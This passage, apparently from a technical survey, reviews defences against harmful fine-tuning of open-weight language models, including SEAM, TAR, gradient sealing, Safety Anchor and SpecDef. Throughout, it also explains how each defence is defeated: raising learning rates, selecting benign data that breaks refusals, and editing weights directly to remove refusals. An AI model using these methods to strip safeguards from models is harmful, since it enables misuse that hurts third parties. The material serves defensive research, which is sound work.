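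In the undefended model, the harmful and benign gradients mixed together on the plot, and Wang and colleagues describe them as inseparable. But the researchers plotted only the second and third components, leaving out the first because the two kinds of gradient differ significantly along it in every model, including the undefended one. The first component accounts for more of the variation than any other, so a classifier that used it could probably tell many of the batches apart. The plot supports only the narrower claim that harmful and benign gradients vary in similar ways apart from this main difference.

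It is also unclear whether the main difference comes from harmfulness, because BeaverTails and Alpaca differ in subject, length and tone too, and any of these could affect the gradients. A better test would compare harmful and harmless answers on the same subjects and in the same style.

Harmful training may be hard to slow without also slowing benign training, even if its gradients are easy to recognise. Suppose harmful gradients are all close to (10, 1) and benign ones close to (10, −1). Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average, here (10, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) and makes the two groups perfectly separable. But the cosine between the original gradients is 0.98, so damping the harmful direction to a tenth would leave benign training with less than 14% of its progress. Damping only the second coordinate, where the groups differ, would barely slow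 the harmful training. A company that runs the training itself could still use the difference to reject suspicious batches, but the large component that the gradients share is a problem for anyone releasing weights.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* compares the gradients of 400 examples of insecure code with those of 400 examples that present insecure code for educational purposes. It computes a table of cosine similarities between the gradients and subtracts each column's average before plotting the table. This makes differences between the groups easier to see, but the plotted values no longer show how similar the original gradients are.

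### Benign examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, which people sometimes cite as evidence that benign and harmful updates are much the same. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found that the damage depends on which harmless examples are used. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on sets of 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. After training on a random 100, the model gave fully harmful answers to 13% of harmful test requests. After training on the 100 whose internal representations were most like those of known harmful examples, it did so for 71%. Choosing examples by gradient gave 67%, about the same as training on 100 openly harmful examples (66%). On a second dataset, Dolly, the gradient method gave 53%, compared with 8% for random examples.

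Some simpler versions of this idea failed. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly examples only by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful examples, fine-tuning on the 100 most similar led to harmful answers 5% of the time, compared with 48% for the 100 least similar. The ranking worked only when it also used the gradients of safe answers. Ranking by representations was unreliable too. On GSM8K, the examples most similar to harmful data did less damage (18%) than the least similar (47%). Resemblance to harmful data evidently isn't the only thing that matters, and how much an example works against refusals may matter as much.

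The cosines in the study were also tiny, ranging from 0.05 for one of the more damaging groups of harmless examples to −0.04 for random selections. Even at 0.05, a defence could damp the harmful direction almost completely with very little effect on benign training. The true overlap may be higher, because noise from individual examples can lower the cosine. Still, harmless data can apparently do serious damage to refusals while having little in common with harmful data. The damage is better evidence that refusals are fragile than that premise 2 is true.

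Later work has reproduced the result only in part. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, used the same gradient-based approach to choose Alpaca examples for two newer models. After full fine-tuning, Llama-3.2 3B scored 3.70 out of 5 for harmfulness with the selected examples and 1.76 with random ones. With LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, the scores were 1.18 and 1.31, so the selected examples did no more damage than random ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, the selected examples did more damage than random ones with both methods.

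If resemblance to harmful data causes the damage, training on the least similar examples should be nearly safe. In the original study, the model gave harmful answers to only 4% of requests after such training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that training on the 100 least similar examples led to harmful answers 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With a second way of ranking the examples, the ones ranked safest did more damage than random ones in one of the three versions. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how badly refusals break but isn't necessary for them to break. Only ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after this kind of damage, which suggests that the benign training had disrupted a fragile behaviour without teaching the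 model much about being harmful.

Springer and colleagues propose an overlap score for whole updates that gives extra weight to the directions in which a model's safe answers are most sensitive to change. With full fine-tuning, the score was much higher for harmful data and bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary benign data. It did not clearly identify the damaging Alpaca examples, and it was unreliable with LoRA. The score also increases with the square of the update's length, so a long update can score higher than a short one in the same direction. It therefore measures likely damage to safety and can't replace ρ.

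They also argue that measurements at the start of training can be misleading. A benign gradient may begin almost at right angles to the sensitive directions and turn towards them as the weights change. Under the conditions of their theory, movement into those directions grows with the square of training time, and the resulting damage grows with the fourth power. They did not measure how strongly gradients turn in real training runs, because doing so required too much computation. The possibility is still a reason to measure overlap at several points in a run, since a low cosine at the first step is only weak evidence that later updates will avoid the sensitive directions.

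### Larger models and new capabilities

The main studies here all used fairly small models. Ponkshe, Wang, Springer, Guo and their colleagues used models with at most 8 billion weights, and He and colleagues tested their selected examples on one model with 13 billion. Guo and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results hold for much larger models. Larger models have more room to use different directions for different tasks, but they might also share more of what they learn between tasks, so it is hard to guess whether the overlap would grow or shrink.

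The harmful data in these five studies consisted of unsafe answers or bad advice. None of the studies trained a model in a dangerous skill, so none measured the overlap between, for example, a course in making viruses more transmissible and a course in vaccine design. In *PMOPD*, training on maths, code and reasoning used different directions. That gives some reason to expect the same of other distant subjects, but it is little evidence about subjects as close as two branches of virology.

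An informative experiment would fine-tune one model on hazardous virology, ordinary virology and an unrelated subject, then compare gradients averaged over many examples at several points in training. It would also compare gradients from two separate samples of ordinary virology. Without that baseline, a cosine of 0.5 between the hazardous and ordinary gradients could mean that they are quite different, or that they are as similar as gradients from any two samples of virology.

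## Separating by the direction of the update

The overlap figures in the previous section mostly describe models that had not been trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. But a gradient depends on the weights as well as the data, so the overlap can change when the weights do. Before release, a developer could look for weights with which the model behaves much as it did originally but responds differently to harmful and benign training.

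### Training against a simulated attacker

Henderson and colleagues, who proposed task blocking, judged a blocked model by comparing it with a model whose weights are random. Suppose an attacker has n examples of a harmful task and tries many fine-tuning settings. The benefit of downloading the released model is

benefit = (best score starting from the released weights) − (best score starting from random weights).

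If the benefit is zero or less, the attacker might as well start from scratch. (They also define a version that counts computation instead of examples, but did not test it.)

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights to raise the harmful loss after that attack while keeping the loss on a desired task low. Training the model to hide the harmful information at release, with no simulated steps, did nothing to stop later fine-tuning. With 16 simulated steps, the harmful task became about as hard to learn as it was from random weights, even though the real attacker could train for up to 1,000 steps.

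The harmful task (identifying a person's gender) and the desired one (identifying their profession) used the same collection of professional biographies. Henderson and colleagues replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

This result is evidence against a broad reading of premise 2, the claim that harmful and benign training share directions. Two tasks with identical texts can still produce updates in different directions, because different labels give different error signals. But the result doesn't help separate the vaccine and weapons groups in the earlier example. When a language model trains on a laboratory protocol, each label is the next word of the protocol, so two groups with the same text also have the same labels.

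The experiment also provides little evidence about trainability. After fine-tuning on small sets of profession examples, the blocked model did better than ordinary BERT-tiny, a very small language model, but MLAC had already trained the blocked model on professions for 50,000 steps. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and leave preserving fine-tunability to future work.

TAR extends the idea to large language models. It first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as removing hazardous knowledge, and then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. To save computation, it doesn't trace how every step of an attack depends on the starting weights. Training the model to raise the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, made that loss very high for the first few simulated steps, but then the attacker recovered. TAR instead rewards high entropy, meaning that the model spreads its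 probability across many possible next words, and this eventually held back the simulated attacker for the whole run. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions and internal representations on ordinary text close to what they were before.

That last term protects harmless performance at the released weights, but the objective doesn't reward fast learning afterwards. The main evidence that the model can still be trained is the economics test described earlier, and economics is far from the hazardous biology and chemistry that TAR was blocking. The resistance is also fragile. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports tests against as many as 28 attacks and up to 5,000 training steps, but the retraining experiment described in the first section got past TAR far sooner by using a higher learning rate.

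### Making the gradients oppose each other

SEAM explicitly pushes benign and harmful gradients toward opposite directions, a cosine of −1. A developer who plans to damp harmful directions would instead want benign gradients at right angles to them, a cosine of 0.

Wang and colleagues start with 4,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails and 4,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Call the gradient on the harmful answers g_a and the gradient on the ordinary instructions g_b. The central part of SEAM's loss is the cosine between them:

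L_sd = cos(g_a, g_b).

Lowering L_sd pushes the harmful and benign gradients toward opposite directions. By the rule in the first section, a harmful step of size η changes the benign loss by about −η(g_a · g_b), which is positive once the gradients oppose each other. If both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8, each step that lowers the harmful loss by about η raises the benign loss by about 0.8η. An attacker who makes the model more compliant with harmful requests therefore also makes it worse at benign tasks.

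A benign step raises the harmful loss for the same reason, which suits the developer. SEAM does not damp updates in any direction. If it damped the harmful direction, a cosine of −0.8 would be bad for benign users.

A short attack might finish before it has done much damage. SEAM therefore includes an unlearning term, which raises the loss on harmful answers before release:

L_ul = −(average loss on harmful answers).

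The attacker then has further to go, and does more damage on the way. Wang and colleagues apply a logarithm to this term to limit its effect on the model's general ability. A third term, L_up, trains the model to refuse the same harmful questions. The full loss is

L = L_ul + α L_up + β L_sd,

with α = 1 and β = 0.01. When the researchers left out L_sd, attacks barely affected general ability, so the collapse does seem to come from the opposed gradients. Leaving out the unlearning term made the damage milder. Without the refusal term, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing.

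Gradient descent on L_sd requires knowing how the cosine changes as the weights move, which means taking the gradient of a gradient. Write n_a and n_b for the two gradients scaled to length 1, and c for their cosine. Then

∇L_sd = H_a(n_b − c n_a)/|g_a| + H_b(n_a − c n_b)/|g_b|.

H_a and H_b are Hessians, tables showing how each slope changes with each weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, each table would have 49 quintillion entries. But the formula only needs each Hessian multiplied by one vector v, and there is a cheap way to estimate that product. Move the weights a short distance ε along v, recalculate the gradient, and see how much it changed:

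Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε.

This takes four gradient calculations per training step, two for each dataset. The theoretical error shrinks with ε, but a very small ε makes the subtraction numerically unstable. Wang and colleagues chose 0.001 after finding that 0.000001 and values of 0.01 or more made the defence worse.

They then attacked Llama-2 7B with 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, repeating each attack 20 times. The table gives the averages. Harmfulness is a classifier's score for the model's answers, and general ability is average accuracy on four standard tests. Before the attack, general ability was 51.6% without SEAM and 50.8% with it.

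| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, undefended | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

At the two highest learning rates, the harmfulness score is near zero because the model has stopped producing sentences. Its sample answers are strings of "to", "the" and punctuation. Training a collapsed model on another 10,000 examples for 50 epochs (passes through the data) raised its general ability from 24.5% to only 25.8% at best. An attacker who trained slowly, at a learning rate of 0.000001, did no better, since general ability had fallen to 39.2% after 12,500 steps and the model had collapsed by 50,000.

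Benign fine-tuning gave almost the same results with and without SEAM. On GSM8K, a school maths test, the undefended model reached 18.8% and the SEAM model 17.3%. In the same order, the two models scored 94.0% and 94.4% on classifying sentiment, 90.0% and 89.7% on sorting news stories, and 40.4% and 43.7% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions. After fine-tuning on three groups of exam subjects (maths and logic, medicine, and law and politics), they scored within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

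These scores are from the end of training, though, and trainability concerns how many steps a model needs, so a model that learns more slowly could have caught up by then. Wang and colleagues also don't report scores on these tasks before fine-tuning, so it is hard to know how much either model learned.

Their test with mixed data is more informative, because it changes the data and keeps the attack settings fixed. At a learning rate of 0.00005, training on nothing but Alpaca left the SEAM model's general ability at 51.5%, whereas training on nothing but harmful answers reduced it to 42.7%. The damage clearly depends on what the user trains on. Alpaca is the most favourable choice of benign data, however, since SEAM had used examples from it to set the trap. (Building the trap with maths questions instead of Alpaca gave similar protection, but the researchers did not report benign fine-tuning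 for that version.)

When 20% of the examples were harmful, the SEAM model's harmfulness was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model, and it kept its general ability, scoring 50.8%. The model didn't collapse, but it also learned little harmful behavior. Opposed gradients would explain this. If g_a and g_b have equal lengths and point in exactly opposite directions, the average gradient of an 80:20 mixture is 0.6g_b, so the harmful examples only slow the benign training.

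SEAM also has to work on harmful data that the developer hasn't seen. BeaverTails has 14 categories of harm, so Wang and colleagues built the defence with seven and attacked with the other seven. At a learning rate of 0.00005, harmfulness was 1.5% with SEAM and 78.5% without. The protection was weaker at 0.00002, where harmfulness was 11.7% with SEAM and 27.1% without. The unseen categories still came from the same dataset, and all of them involved removing refusals.

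The hardest benign case they tried was 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with suitable answers. In a separate test, the SEAM model wrongly refused 16% of safe prompts before this training and 8% afterwards. It still refused 98% of unsafe prompts, while the undefended model refused 90% after the same training. The SEAM model's general ability also rose slightly. This is encouraging, because such data ought to resemble harmful data more than sentiment or news data does. But the researchers trained with LoRA, which sets off the trap only weakly. Even openly harmful training with LoRA left the SEAM model's general ability at about 48%.

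The defence reduced general ability more in other models before any attack. Llama-3.1 8B fell from 61.5% to 55.2%, and Qwen2.5 7B fell from 65.9% to 63.3%.

None of these tests involved a dangerous skill, and the geometry suggests that SEAM would have trouble separating one from closely related benign subjects. Suppose that, at SEAM's weights, the gradient for hazardous virology has a cosine of −0.9 with the gradient for general instructions and 0.9 with the gradient for ordinary virology. The first pair is about 154 degrees apart and the second about 26, so the gradient for ordinary virology must be at least 128 degrees from the one for general instructions, a cosine of −0.62 or lower. A vaccine researcher's fine-tuning would then wreck the model too. To avoid this conflict, the gradient for ordinary virology would need a cosine below about 0.44 with the one for hazardous virology. SEAM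 would have to make the two virology gradients less similar while also making the hazardous one oppose general instructions, and nobody has shown that it can.

### Shrinking the gradient on forbidden material

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make forbidden material produce a small gradient. They first bound how much an attacker can gain from one gradient step.

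Let F be a smooth score for the forbidden capability, and let the attacker take one step, −ηg_a. To a first approximation, F changes by −η(∇F · g_a). Now let D be a set of directions that contains ∇F, so that movement outside D has no first-order effect on the score. Only the part of g_a inside D matters, and therefore

gain in one step ≤ ηK|P_D g_a| + (terms in η²),

where P_D g_a is that part and K is a limit on how steeply the score can change. Shrinking P_D g_a lowers the ceiling on the attacker's first step.

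Li and colleagues call the separation between D and everything else an idealisation. For one score at one point it is a mild assumption, since D could be the line along ∇F. The bound also leaves out the benign gradient, which is a more important gap. Benign training might depend on the same directions, in which case shrinking the gradient there would slow it too.

The bound explains why a model's answers at release are a poor guide to its resistance. Suppose the output for a forbidden question is w · v, with w = 0, so the output is 0 whatever v is. If the attacker trains towards an output of 1, the first step raises the output by η when v = 1, but by only 0.01η when v = 0.1. The two models give the same output at release, but the first starts learning 100 times faster.

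A developer can't calculate g_a before release without the attacker's data, so the method uses a trial run on similar material. Li and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They used Qwen3.5-2B, which had learned facts about 180 of the authors but had never seen the other 20. For each of those 20, they gave four facts to the defender and eight different facts to the attacker.

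They briefly trained a disposable copy of the model on the defender's facts and recorded how much each internal channel changed. Then they trained the original model on the attacker's facts and recorded the changes again. When the channels were ranked by how much they changed, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.617 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship), and the correlation was positive in all 24 layers. So the trial run predicted fairly well which channels the attack would change most.

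However, they report no equivalent run on harmless facts. Some channels may change a lot during any kind of training, so a correlation between two runs on forbidden material doesn't show whether the channels involved are specific to that material.

Next, they blocked learning in the 10% of channels in each layer that had changed most in the trial run. This reduced what the model learned from the attacker's facts by 24.35%. Blocking randomly chosen channels had less effect, so the channels that changed most matter to the attack. But they did this inside the attacker's training loop, which the developer of an open-weight model can't access, so the figure doesn't measure how well a released model would be protected.

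The defence that they propose for release, Gradient-Sealed Unlearning, uses gates that already exist in Llama and Qwen models. Each gate turns an input z into

z / (1 + e^(−z)).

The gradient for the gate's weights is multiplied by the slope of this curve. The slope is 0.5 at z = 0, but its size is only about 0.05 at z = −4 and 0.001 at z = −9. A training example that makes z very negative can therefore hardly change those weights.

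The developer starts with the trial run and picks out gates whose inputs rose as the copy learned the forbidden material. The developer then discards the copy, returns to the original weights and trains them with a penalty whenever a chosen gate's input is above a threshold τ:

penalty = average of max(0, z − τ)² over the forbidden examples.

Two further terms make forbidden answers less likely and preserve normal performance. For Qwen3.5-2B, the threshold was −4 and the method chose 1,232 gates, which is 5% of the channels in each of four layers.

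This challenges premise 3 because z depends on the example. The same weights can leave a gate open for one text and nearly closed for another. Unlike the removable layer in *Gradient Immunity*, these gates are part of how the model normally works, so deleting them would damage it.

But so far the gates close only slightly and not very selectively. Sealing reduced their average slope by 24% on the defender's facts and 23% on the attacker's facts, but also by 11% on facts about the other 180 authors. On the attacker's facts, gate inputs were below the threshold only about 3% of the time. Ten epochs of attack then undid most of the change, raising the average slope from 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.40 in the original model.

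It isn't clear that sealing slows harmful learning. Li and colleagues measure extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model predicts without a mistake, counting back from the end. In Qwen3.5-2B, ten epochs of attack raised extraction strength from 3.4% to 5.4% with the defence and from 6.0% to 6.9% without it. The defended model ended lower because it started lower, but it gained more than twice as much. A version of the defence without the sealing penalty also gained less than the full defence, going from 4.6% to 5.8%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence shows lower extraction within the attack's budget, not slower learning.

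The protection also varied a great deal between models. In Qwen3.5-9B, extraction strength after five epochs was 92.9% with the defence and 90.9% without it when the attacker and defender had different facts. When they had the same facts, the defence brought it down to 45.1%. (The attack on this model used a learning rate ten times as high as the one on the 2B model, so size may not be the reason for the difference.)

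For hazardous biology, Li and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, which already contained knowledge of the subject. After 125 steps of retraining, the defended model scored 34.1% and the undefended one 65.4%, while guessing would give about 25%. But RMU, an older unlearning method without sealing, scored nearly as low, at 34.8%.

To test benign learning, they defended three models against the facts about the 20 authors, then fine-tuned the defended and undefended versions on economics for two epochs. This is a better test of trainability than SEAM's, because it compares the two versions after the same amount of training. The loss of the defended Qwen3.5-2B fell from 2.541 to 2.217, and that of the undefended version from 2.473 to 2.212. For all three models, the final losses of the two versions were within 0.005 of each other.

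Economics training raised accuracy on economics questions from 43.5% to 44.6% in the defended Llama-3.2 1B and from 60.9% to 63.6% in the defended Llama-3.2 3B, nearly matching the undefended 3B model. In Qwen3.5-2B, accuracy fell slightly with and without the defence. The training didn't remove the protection, since a later attack on Qwen3.5-2B reached an extraction strength of 5.1% with the defence and 6.5% without it. Each result comes from a single run.

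Sealing evidently did little to hinder training on economics. But this only counts as separation if sealing also slows harmful training, which these experiments don't establish. Economics is also an easy test because it has little to do with invented authors. A harder test would be to teach the defended model facts about 20 new, harmless invented authors.

### Routes that remain open

The earlier objection from *Safety Anchor*, that training can get around a limited set of blocked directions, applies to both SEAM and gradient sealing. *Safety Anchor* adds that the alternative routes can be nearly at right angles to one another, so blocking one does little to block the rest.

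The paper tests the objection on four defences, none of which is SEAM or gradient sealing. One is Booster, which *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. During safety training, Booster takes a small simulated step on harmful data and measures how much the harmful gradient changes. It uses the difference to move the weights towards a region where such a step would make little progress. In *Safety Anchor*, a Booster model fine-tuned on data that was 10% harmful gave harmful answers to 62% of harmful questions, averaged over four tasks, compared with 71% for a model with no defence. That fits the objection, since Booster prepares the model for one small step in one direction at a time.

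Gradient sealing is vulnerable to the same problem. It closes gates in a small share of the channels in two to four layers, and the attacker can train everything else. In the blocking experiment, the model still learned about three quarters as much as before, even with learning completely blocked in 10% of the channels in every layer. A developer could seal more gates, but would then have to keep them open for a wider range of harmless material, and the 11% fall in slope on harmless facts suggests this is already difficult.

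The objection applies less directly to SEAM, which compares the whole harmful gradient with the whole benign one instead of blocking a list of directions. Ordinary training also follows the whole gradient. Still, the product g_a · g_b is a sum over all the weights, and a negative sum can include positive parts, so the trap may be weaker against someone who trains only part of the model. Wang and colleagues tested this by freezing 11 middle layers during an attack. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the trap was slightly weaker but still worked. General ability fell to 45.1%, compared with 42.7% without freezing, and harmfulness stayed low at 6.1%.

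SEAM failed against a different kind of attack, which disables refusals by editing the weights directly instead of training on harmful data. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. Extra training on more varied refusals reduced the attack's success rate to 36%. Opposed gradients only hinder attackers who use gradients to train the model. This weakness matters most for refusal removal, where the model already has the knowledge the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a skill the model lacks will probably need gradients to teach it.

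The alternative in *Safety Anchor* is to stop constraining the weights and constrain the last step before the output. A language model turns its final internal state, h, into a score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word):

score of token t = h · w_t,

where w_t is a fixed list of numbers for that token. However the weights inside the model change, a harmful answer has to pass through h. The method takes a few dangerous questions, called anchors, and records the state h_ref that the safe model produces for each. During fine-tuning, it penalises any movement away from those states:

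loss = task loss + λ × average of |h − h_ref|² over the anchors.

With eight anchors, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B gave harmful answers to an average of 5.7% of harmful questions, compared with 70.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Average performance on the users' tasks was almost the same, at 78.2% with the anchors and 78.1% without them. A single anchor worked almost as well as eight, apparently because the model's final states for different harmful questions are close together and far from those for harmless ones. When the researchers applied the constraint two layers earlier, 55.9% of answers were still harmful, which they attribute to the later layers rebuilding what the constraint had suppressed.

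The penalty separates harmful from benign training well, but only if someone applies it at every training step. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can do that, but people who download the weights can leave the penalty out, so the method doesn't resolve the objection for open-weight developers.

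## Separating by data distribution and curvature

Most defences in the previous section are designed to change the direction or size of the harmful gradient. A developer can also change the curvature of the loss, which limits how far an optimiser can move in one step without overshooting. Curvature depends on the training data as well as the weights, so in principle a developer could release a model that learns slowly from harmful data and quickly from other data.

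### Why curvature limits speed

The Hessian, the previous section's table of how each slope changes with each weight, contains these curvatures. For the first task in the two-weight example (inputs 1 and 2, squared error), its rows are (2, 4) and (4, 8). The curvature is 10 along the gradient's direction, (1, 2), and 0 along (2, −1), where moving the weights doesn't change the output.

When the loss is quadratic, as it is here, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in a direction of curvature λ by

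1 − ηλ,

where η is the learning rate. With λ = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 removes the error in one step. Any rate above 0.2 makes the error grow, which is why the rate of 0.3 in the first section overshot.

A real model has many directions with different curvatures, and plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all of them, so the steepest direction sets the limit. If the user chooses η = 1/λ_max, each step multiplies the error in the flattest direction by

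1 − λ_min/λ_max = 1 − 1/κ.

Here κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. When κ is 1, one step is enough. Cutting the error in the flattest direction to 1% of its starting value takes about 16 steps when κ is 4 and about 71 when κ is 16. For large κ, the number of steps is roughly proportional to κ.

### Raising the curvature for all data

SpecDef, the defence by Rosati and colleagues that slows all training, rescales weights as in the u · v example in the second section, but by a far larger factor. Suppose the developer replaces a weight of 1 with two weights in a row, 1,000 and 0.001. Changing the second weight by 0.001 now has the same effect as changing the original weight by 1. The curvature for that weight is a million times higher, so the largest safe learning rate is a million times lower. The rest of the model has to train at that rate too,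 so its weights hardly change.

SpecDef does this to whole weight matrices by multiplying their largest singular values (the sizes of their main pieces) by a number α, then adding a layer that reverses the change. Even with α at one billion, scores on general tests changed by at most about one percentage point. Many language models stop learning at learning rates below 0.000001, so the developer only has to make training unstable at all higher rates.

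Rosati and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which an earlier method had removed hazardous biology. With α at 10,000, retraining the model on that subject failed at all five learning rates they tried. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, usually doubled within about ten steps. Protecting the model's refusals against training on BeaverTails required a larger α. Some runs remained stable at 10,000, and α had to reach one million before all of them broke down.

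A defence's selectivity can be measured as the factor by which it slows harmful training divided by the factor by which it slows benign training. SpecDef is designed to slow both equally, giving a selectivity of 1. The researchers' lower bound on the curvature multiplies a matrix's largest singular value by terms that depend on the data and the other layers, and a large enough α outweighs differences in those terms. They also prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training to any model defended this way, though this requires a linear increase in the model's size.

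*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) slows all training by a different method. It replaces some of the main blocks in a model with stacks of 140 to 150 thin layers that compute nearly the same thing with about as many weights. The extra layers add more to the memory needed for training than for running the model, because only training requires storing every layer's intermediate results. In a test on a small Qwen model, the lock multiplied the computation needed to reach the locked model's best loss by at least 6.4. Sakamoto and colleagues accept that this slows harmless users too. The advantage over a selective defence is that an attacker can't avoid the slowdown by choosing different data.

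### Flat regions and higher learning rates

The failure of TAR described in the first section was one result of a broader test. Rosati and colleagues retrained models protected by ten earlier defences on hazardous biology, at several learning rates, and counted the steps each needed to pass 60% accuracy. The table shows three of the defences, with the final accuracy in brackets. Runs that stopped at 510 steps did not pass 60%.

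| Model | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 93 steps (61%) | 20 steps (63%) | 10 steps (61%) |
| RMU | 510 steps (56%) | 30 steps (63%) | 23 steps (65%) |
| RepNoise | 510 steps (47%) | 30 steps (63%) | 33 steps (65%) |
| GradDiff | 510 steps (44%) | 70 steps (62%) | 50 steps (62%) |

At the highest rate, all ten defended models passed 60% in 20 to 126 steps, and even 126 steps is a very small obstacle. The defended models took two to thirteen times as many steps as the undefended model, but part of that gap may be because the undefended model started higher, at 48%.

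These defences evidently don't work by raising curvature as SpecDef does, since Rosati and colleagues found that the singular values of the defended models' weights were close to those of an ordinary model. They suggest that the defences instead put the model in a region where the loss is unusually flat for the harmful data. A small learning rate makes little progress there, but a larger one can cross it. To test this, they slightly increased the curvature of seven defended models that had resisted training at a low rate, and six then passed 60%. The undefended model also learned faster after this change, so some of the effect wasn't specific to the defended models.

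This kind of flatness could at least be selective, because it depends on the data. Rosati and colleagues mention that several of the earlier defences still let users fine-tune the model on unrelated tasks. *Antibody* (2026) describes a defence that deliberately creates such flatness during safety training. It moves a language model towards weights where the loss on harmful examples is flat, so that later harmful examples have less influence. As with damping, though, the attacker can compensate by raising the learning rate, unless the loss on the same data is steep in other directions. The condition number therefore has to be high for the harmful data and low for the benign data.

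### Making the slowdown depend on the data

Zheng, Bai and colleagues work out when this is possible in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. They study linear probing, a simple kind of fine-tuning in which a frozen feature extractor turns each input into a list of features and the user trains only a final layer that combines them. In their theory, the extractor just multiplies the input by a square matrix θ. If X holds the training inputs, one per row, and Y holds the correct answers, the user looks for the final weights w that minimise

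|Xθw − Y|².

Differentiating twice with respect to w gives the Hessian, apart from a factor of 2 that doesn't affect the condition number:

H(θ) = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX.

K is the data covariance matrix, which measures how widely the inputs spread in each direction. The developer fixes θ before release, but K depends on the user's data, so the same θ can give two users different condition numbers. This is a special case of the fixed matrix P in the second section, with P = θθᵀ.

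Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if it meets three conditions. Write K_H for the covariance of the harmful data and K_B for that of the benign data. The first two conditions are

κ(θᵀK_Hθ) ≫ κ(K_H) and κ(θᵀK_Bθ) ≤ κ(K_B).

So the extractor must make the harmful task much harder to learn than it would be from the raw inputs, without making the benign task any harder. The third condition is that the model still performs well on the benign task. In the linear case, this holds whenever θ is invertible, because the final layer can compensate for θ.

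For example, take two input features. Let the harmful data spread more widely in the first and the benign data in the second:

K_H = diag(4, 1), K_B = diag(1, 4), θ = diag(2, 1),

where diag lists the entries on a matrix's diagonal and all the others are zero. Without the extractor, both condition numbers are 4. With it, the harmful Hessian is diag(16, 1) and the benign one is diag(4, 4), so the harmful condition number rises to 16 and the benign one falls to 1. By the earlier calculation, cutting the error to 1% now takes about 71 steps instead of 16 on the harmful task, and one step instead of 16 on the benign task.

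If the two tasks have equal covariances, their Hessians are equal for every θ, so no choice of extractor can slow one task more than the other.

The definition includes only the benign task used in pretraining, but a user may fine-tune on a different one. Suppose a new benign dataset has covariance diag(2, 1). The same extractor turns this into diag(8, 1), raising the condition number from 2 to 8, the same fourfold increase as for the harmful task. The extractor's effect depends on the shape of the data distribution, which is similar for the new dataset and the harmful one.

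Zheng and colleagues also discuss the angles between the singular vectors of the two covariances, which are the main directions in which each dataset spreads. They write that if these directions align perfectly when sorted by amount of spread, no θ can both maximise the harmful condition number and minimise the benign one. This is too strong if it means that no useful separation is possible. For example, K_H = diag(2, 1) and K_B = diag(10, 1) align perfectly, but dividing the first feature by √10 raises the harmful condition number from 2 to 5 and lowers the benign one from 10 to 1. Separation is impossible when the covariances are proportional, meaning that the spreads have the same directions and the same relative sizes.

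### Training an extractor to separate the tasks

To find a suitable θ, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties, or regularizers, to the ordinary training loss. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the curvatures in a Hessian, the penalties are

R_well = ½(λ_max² − average of λᵢ²), for the benign data,

R_ill = 2 / (average of λᵢ² − λ_min²), for the harmful data.

R_well is zero when the benign loss curves equally in all directions. R_ill gets smaller as the lowest harmful curvature falls further below the average. In the two-feature example, the extractor lowers R_well from 3.75 to 0 and R_ill from about 0.27 to 0.016. The paper proves that, with a suitable correction to the gradient, a small enough step on R_well alone lowers the benign condition number and a small enough step on R_ill alone raises the harmful one. The proof doesn't cover steps that combine both penalties with the training loss, so the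 developer still has to balance the three by experiment.

The first test used house sale records with 79 input features. Predicting the sale price was the stand-in for the harmful task, and predicting the plot size was the benign task. The method multiplied the harmful condition number by about 19 and the benign one by 0.053. With R_ill alone, which targets only the harmful task, the harmful condition number rose 90-fold and the benign one 72-fold. Conditioning therefore worsened by similar amounts on both tasks, almost exactly as the argument in the second section predicts, until the method added the penalty that protects benign learning.

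The paper divides the change in the harmful condition number by the change in the benign one, giving a ratio of 356 for house prices. This is similar to selectivity, but the ratio also rises when a defence speeds up benign training, which a developer may not need. The harmful task in that test became only about 19 times worse conditioned. In a second test, on recognising handwritten digits, the method separated all 90 pairs of tasks, and the harmful condition number rose about sixfold on average.

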